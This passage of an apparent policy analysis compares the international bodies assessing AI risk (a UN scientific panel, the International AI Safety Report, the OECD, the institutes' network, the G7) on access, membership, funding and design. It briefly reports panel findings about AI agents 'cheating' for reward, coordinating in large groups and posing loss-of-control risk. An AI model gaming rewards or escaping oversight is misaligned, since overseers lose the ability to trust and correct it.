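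The UN panel depended on this kind of work. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Counting these required OpenAI's records, and the panel cited METR's report. The UN can therefore turn an investigation into an official assessment within weeks, but it needs others to investigate first.

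In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel also chose the wrong approach, treating a company's failure of security and oversight as a technical question about the model. They wanted more attention to who built the system, what incentives its developers had and who should be liable.

This is partly unfair. The UN's default interpretation was neglected cybersecurity, and the panel did discuss civil liability, including difficulties such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. The panel couldn't have campaigned for liability laws, because its mandate rules out prescribing policy.

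Tucker and colleagues make a better point about the panel's language. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but then writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the group's benefit, which sounds like a claim about motive. Reviewers might have caught the sentence if they'd had a few more weeks, so the panel's speed probably hurt its credibility somewhat.

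### Who can see the evidence

The UN panel's job is to review existing research, and it has no power to test models or inspect companies. The safety report has the same limitation. Pouget and colleagues noted that the process behind its interim edition could not take in classified or proprietary data. The OECD relies on what companies choose to write in its questionnaire, and the Network's joint tests used public models, as far as anyone has disclosed. Only a few national institutes, chiefly the British and American ones, and invited researchers such as METR have examined unreleased models or internal records.

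Very few bodies outside the UN have this large advantage over it. Kenya gains some testing skills from its membership in the Network, but no right to know what British staff find in an unreleased model. A body can also lose the advantage suddenly, as Britain did in September, when the US government told companies to hold back their models.

Findings that rely on private access are also harder to check. Anyone can follow the UN panel's references and decide whether they support the text, but outsiders can't examine the examples that Anthropic showed only to METR. Officials making a decision will usually want the better-informed finding, though those who have to defend the decision in public may prefer one that others can check.

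The UN can also call on fewer specialists. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists three UN University staff who helped edit and draft its preliminary report, plus nine rapporteurs from UN agencies. The safety report's secretariat had 14 people, nine of them from an institute that tests models. Pouget and colleagues warned in 2024 that the UN would struggle to match this expertise.

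To address the lack of data, they proposed a "trusted intermediary" that would collect information from companies, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass the rest to scientists. They thought AI institutes were well placed to do this. The shared repository of test findings in the Paris declaration comes closest to the idea, but it has no host yet. UN Secretary-General António Guterres tried something simpler in September, when dpa-AFX reported that he had encouraged experts from frontier companies and AI institutes to engage with the panel, though his invitation gives the panel no right to see any information.

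### Who belongs

The next table shows how many countries belong to each body in their own right and their combined population, using UN estimates for 2025. The last row gives the nationalities of the UN panel's 40 members, who serve as individuals.

| Body | Countries | Share of UN member states | Share of world population | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 | 4% | 10% | Outside |
| The Network | 9 | 5% | 10% | Outside |
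| OECD | 38 | 20% | 17% | Outside, with "Key Partner" status |
| Global Partnership | 47 | 24% | 40% | Outside |
| Safety report's advisory panel, 2026 | 29 | 15% | 58% | One nominee |
| UN panel's members | 37 | 19% | 68% | Two members |

The EU also takes part in G7 meetings and is a member of the Network. Counting all its member states would raise those two population shares to about 13% and 14%.

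The safety report's panel has 18 fewer countries than the Global Partnership but covers far more of the world's people, mostly because of India and China. The share of the world's population covered falls to 22% for the Global Partnership without India, and to 23% for the safety report without India and China. Countries also have different powers in each body. China's nominee to the safety report can comment on a draft, while at the UN China can vote on who sits on the UN's panel and help decide what the Global Dialogue discusses.

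The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Measured by computing power rather than population, the G7 and the Network look much stronger than the safety report's panel, which no longer has an American nominee.

None of the bodies in the table has the support of both the American and the Chinese governments. The two did cooperate in 2023, when both were among the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, along with Brazil, India and Nigeria (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024, *Securing the Future of GenAI*). The safety report grew out of the Bletchley summit but lost the support of the United States two years later.

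### Does exclusion matter?

Pouget and colleagues argue that governments with no part in an assessment may not act on it. They point out that many countries worry less about advanced AI than about missing its economic benefits, and that a report on risks alone can seem to reflect the priorities of a few rich states. They also note that the OECD's limited membership and reputation as a rich countries' club hampered it in negotiations on a global tax treaty.

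The OECD's record on AI gives only mixed support to the argument that excluding countries weakens these bodies. China, Russia and other non-members quickly endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, and dozens of countries have joined the Friends Group of a G7 process they did not design. Exclusion seems to matter little when a text requires almost nothing of its signatories. It would probably matter much more if the same bodies tried to say which models are too dangerous to release.

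Small groups of similar countries certainly agree faster, as the G7's five months show. Their defenders say they also agree on more, but a quick agreement can have little substance, and the G7 has found agreement harder since 2023. Canada and France are the only members certain to have signed the Paris declaration, and G7 ministers could not settle on a coordinating group in October.

Universality also has a drawback, since the UN's ban on military subjects limits what its panel can write about chemical and biological weapons. The safety report has no such limit, and it can be published without full agreement. Ireland's representative objected that the tone of the interim edition was "excessively negative", and the report included that dissent.

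### Who pays and who can leave

The safety report depends most heavily on one government, but Labour kept it going after the Conservative government that commissioned it lost power in July 2024. The American change of government in 2025 did more damage. The United States later declined to back the safety report and opposed the UN panel, but it stayed in the OECD and the Network.

This suggests that a body is safer from a hostile government when it works on methods than when it publishes conclusions about risk, though the evidence is thin because it comes from a single change of government. Pouget and colleagues similarly rated the institutes' network in 2024 as the candidate host least likely to suffer from political disputes, because its work was technical and its membership small.

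No single government can close the UN panel, which carried on after the United States opposed its list of members and lost the vote. But the panel relies on donations from three governments and one foundation, and its members' terms end in early 2029, when the General Assembly will have to fill the seats again. An American administration that still objects could call another vote or persuade donors to stop giving.

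The OECD has the steadiest income because 38 governments pay dues, and in return they control what it publishes. The safety report and METR have much more freedom over their text, but their funding for next year is much less certain. The UN panel falls between them. Its mandate is secure and its findings do not need government approval, but its funding is uncertain. As UN experts on mission, its members must also promise not to take instructions from any government. This promise matters most for members who work for a state or a state-owned company, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they keep it.

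### Two assessments instead of one

Researchers who studied these trade-offs before the UN panel existed mostly recommended dividing the work. Pouget and colleagues drew on an expert workshop held in July 2024 and argued that no single process could be fast, broad, rigorous and acceptable to every government. Including more countries slows the work. Insisting on peer-reviewed papers leaves out the newest evidence, much of which companies hold. They proposed two reports:

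- The UN would cover a wide range of risks and benefits over a cycle of several years. Governments would help to write it, as they do at the IPCC, because negotiating the text would itself build support for acting on it.
- Another organisation would publish a report at least yearly on the risks of advanced AI alone. Independent scientists would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions.

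The UN could formally request the yearly report as one source for its own, and the two could share advisers. But neither should have to wait for the other or match its conclusions. Pouget and colleagues also warned the UN against relying on the yearly report alone for advanced AI, because countries that had no part in it might reject both reports. If the world could manage only one process, they thought a UN-led scientific report was the most viable.

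They found no perfect host for the yearly report. The OECD had the best record of producing such work but left out China. The Network would bring technical knowledge, but its institutes were young and few. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent and inclusive, but it raised money project by project.

Other proposals relied more on existing bodies. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) urged policymakers to use the expertise at the OECD and the Global Partnership, for example to work out where countries' approaches to managing risk are equivalent. Two years later, G7 ministers had still agreed only to discuss these equivalences. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, researchers at Oxford wanted the AI institutes to write a joint report once or twice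 a year. The Network has instead published guidance on testing.

### What the 2024 paper got right

| What Pouget and colleagues expected or feared | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Britain might have to keep running the safety report until others were ready | Right. No new host has come forward |
| An outside report could influence the UN without a formal tie | Right. The UN panel cites the safety report in seven places |
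| The same scientists might work on both | Right. At least four have |
| A UN panel led by scientists might dilute the treatment of AI risks | Wrong so far. Its first brief was about loss of control |
| Such a panel would miss the support that comes from involving governments | Unclear. Most governments backed its members, but none has approved its findings |
| The United States might complain that a broad assessment played down risk | Wrong. It objected to the UN's role in AI altogether |
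| Dramatic disputes inside the Network were unlikely | Half right. Nobody left, but Washington interrupted Britain's access to American models |

The paper predicted the behavior of scientists and institutions well, but it was poor at predicting the behavior of the United States, which changed presidents five months after the paper came out.

The most important departure from the plan is that the UN chose a design for its own body close to one that Pouget and colleagues had considered, based on the UN's committee on atomic radiation. In that model, the General Assembly appoints scientists, and governments review drafts without approving them. Pouget and colleagues thought it would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

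As a result, experts write and control both existing assessments, and governments don't negotiate the text of either. The UN panel is quicker and franker than the body Pouget and colleagues wanted. But they wanted the UN involved mainly to get ministries to accept a shared text, and nobody is doing that slow work. The Global Dialogue could do some of it, but it meets for only a couple of days a year and doesn't have to adopt the panel's findings.

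### The cost of so many bodies

This arrangement takes less expert time than it might seem, though wasting experts is its critics' first concern. If each of the OECD's 500 experts gives the minimum of 30 hours a year, the total is 15,000 hours, about what eight or nine people work in a year. But few people know frontier models well and are trusted by several governments. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped to found the International Dialogues and sat on the committee behind the Singapore Consensus, so four of these projects would suffer if he fell ill.

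Small governments face a similar shortage. Kenya belongs to the Network, has a nominee on the safety report's panel, joined the G7's October talks on young people and takes part in the UN's Dialogue. Each has its own drafts and meetings, and the same few officials probably handle most of them. Consolidating these efforts would help Kenya more than it would help the United States.

Critics also fear that governments will choose whichever body gives the advice they like, a practice scholars of international relations call forum shopping. This is already happening to some extent. Japan promotes its own Hiroshima Process, China prefers the UN, and the United States avoids the bodies that publish conclusions about AI risk. But closing the alternatives might not help. A government that rejects the UN panel's findings won't start accepting them if the safety report ends, and it may stop listening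 to anyone.

Some researchers defend the overlap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes the views of Klein and Patrick, and of Roberts and others, who consider a single strong institution unrealistic for now. They would strengthen the existing "regime complex", a loose set of institutions that govern the same subject without a clear hierarchy. Different countries would join different groups, starting with non-binding agreements that might lead to firmer ones. Roberts and others add that an expert body could informally identify common goals.

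Overlap between assessors has already helped in one case. The UN panel's September brief gave governments a more worrying account of loss of control than the safety report's February summary, because it could use newer evidence. If there had been only one assessor, reporting on a fixed yearly cycle, officials might have waited months for an update.

The defenders' favourite example is climate policy, where treaties, UN agencies, small groups of countries and business coalitions work side by side. Most of those bodies use the IPCC as their common scientific reference, so countries that disagree about emissions cuts can still argue from the same findings. AI has no equivalent. Having several bodies make rules for AI may be manageable, but having separate accounts of the evidence is riskier, especially if Washington and Beijing each come to trust a different one.
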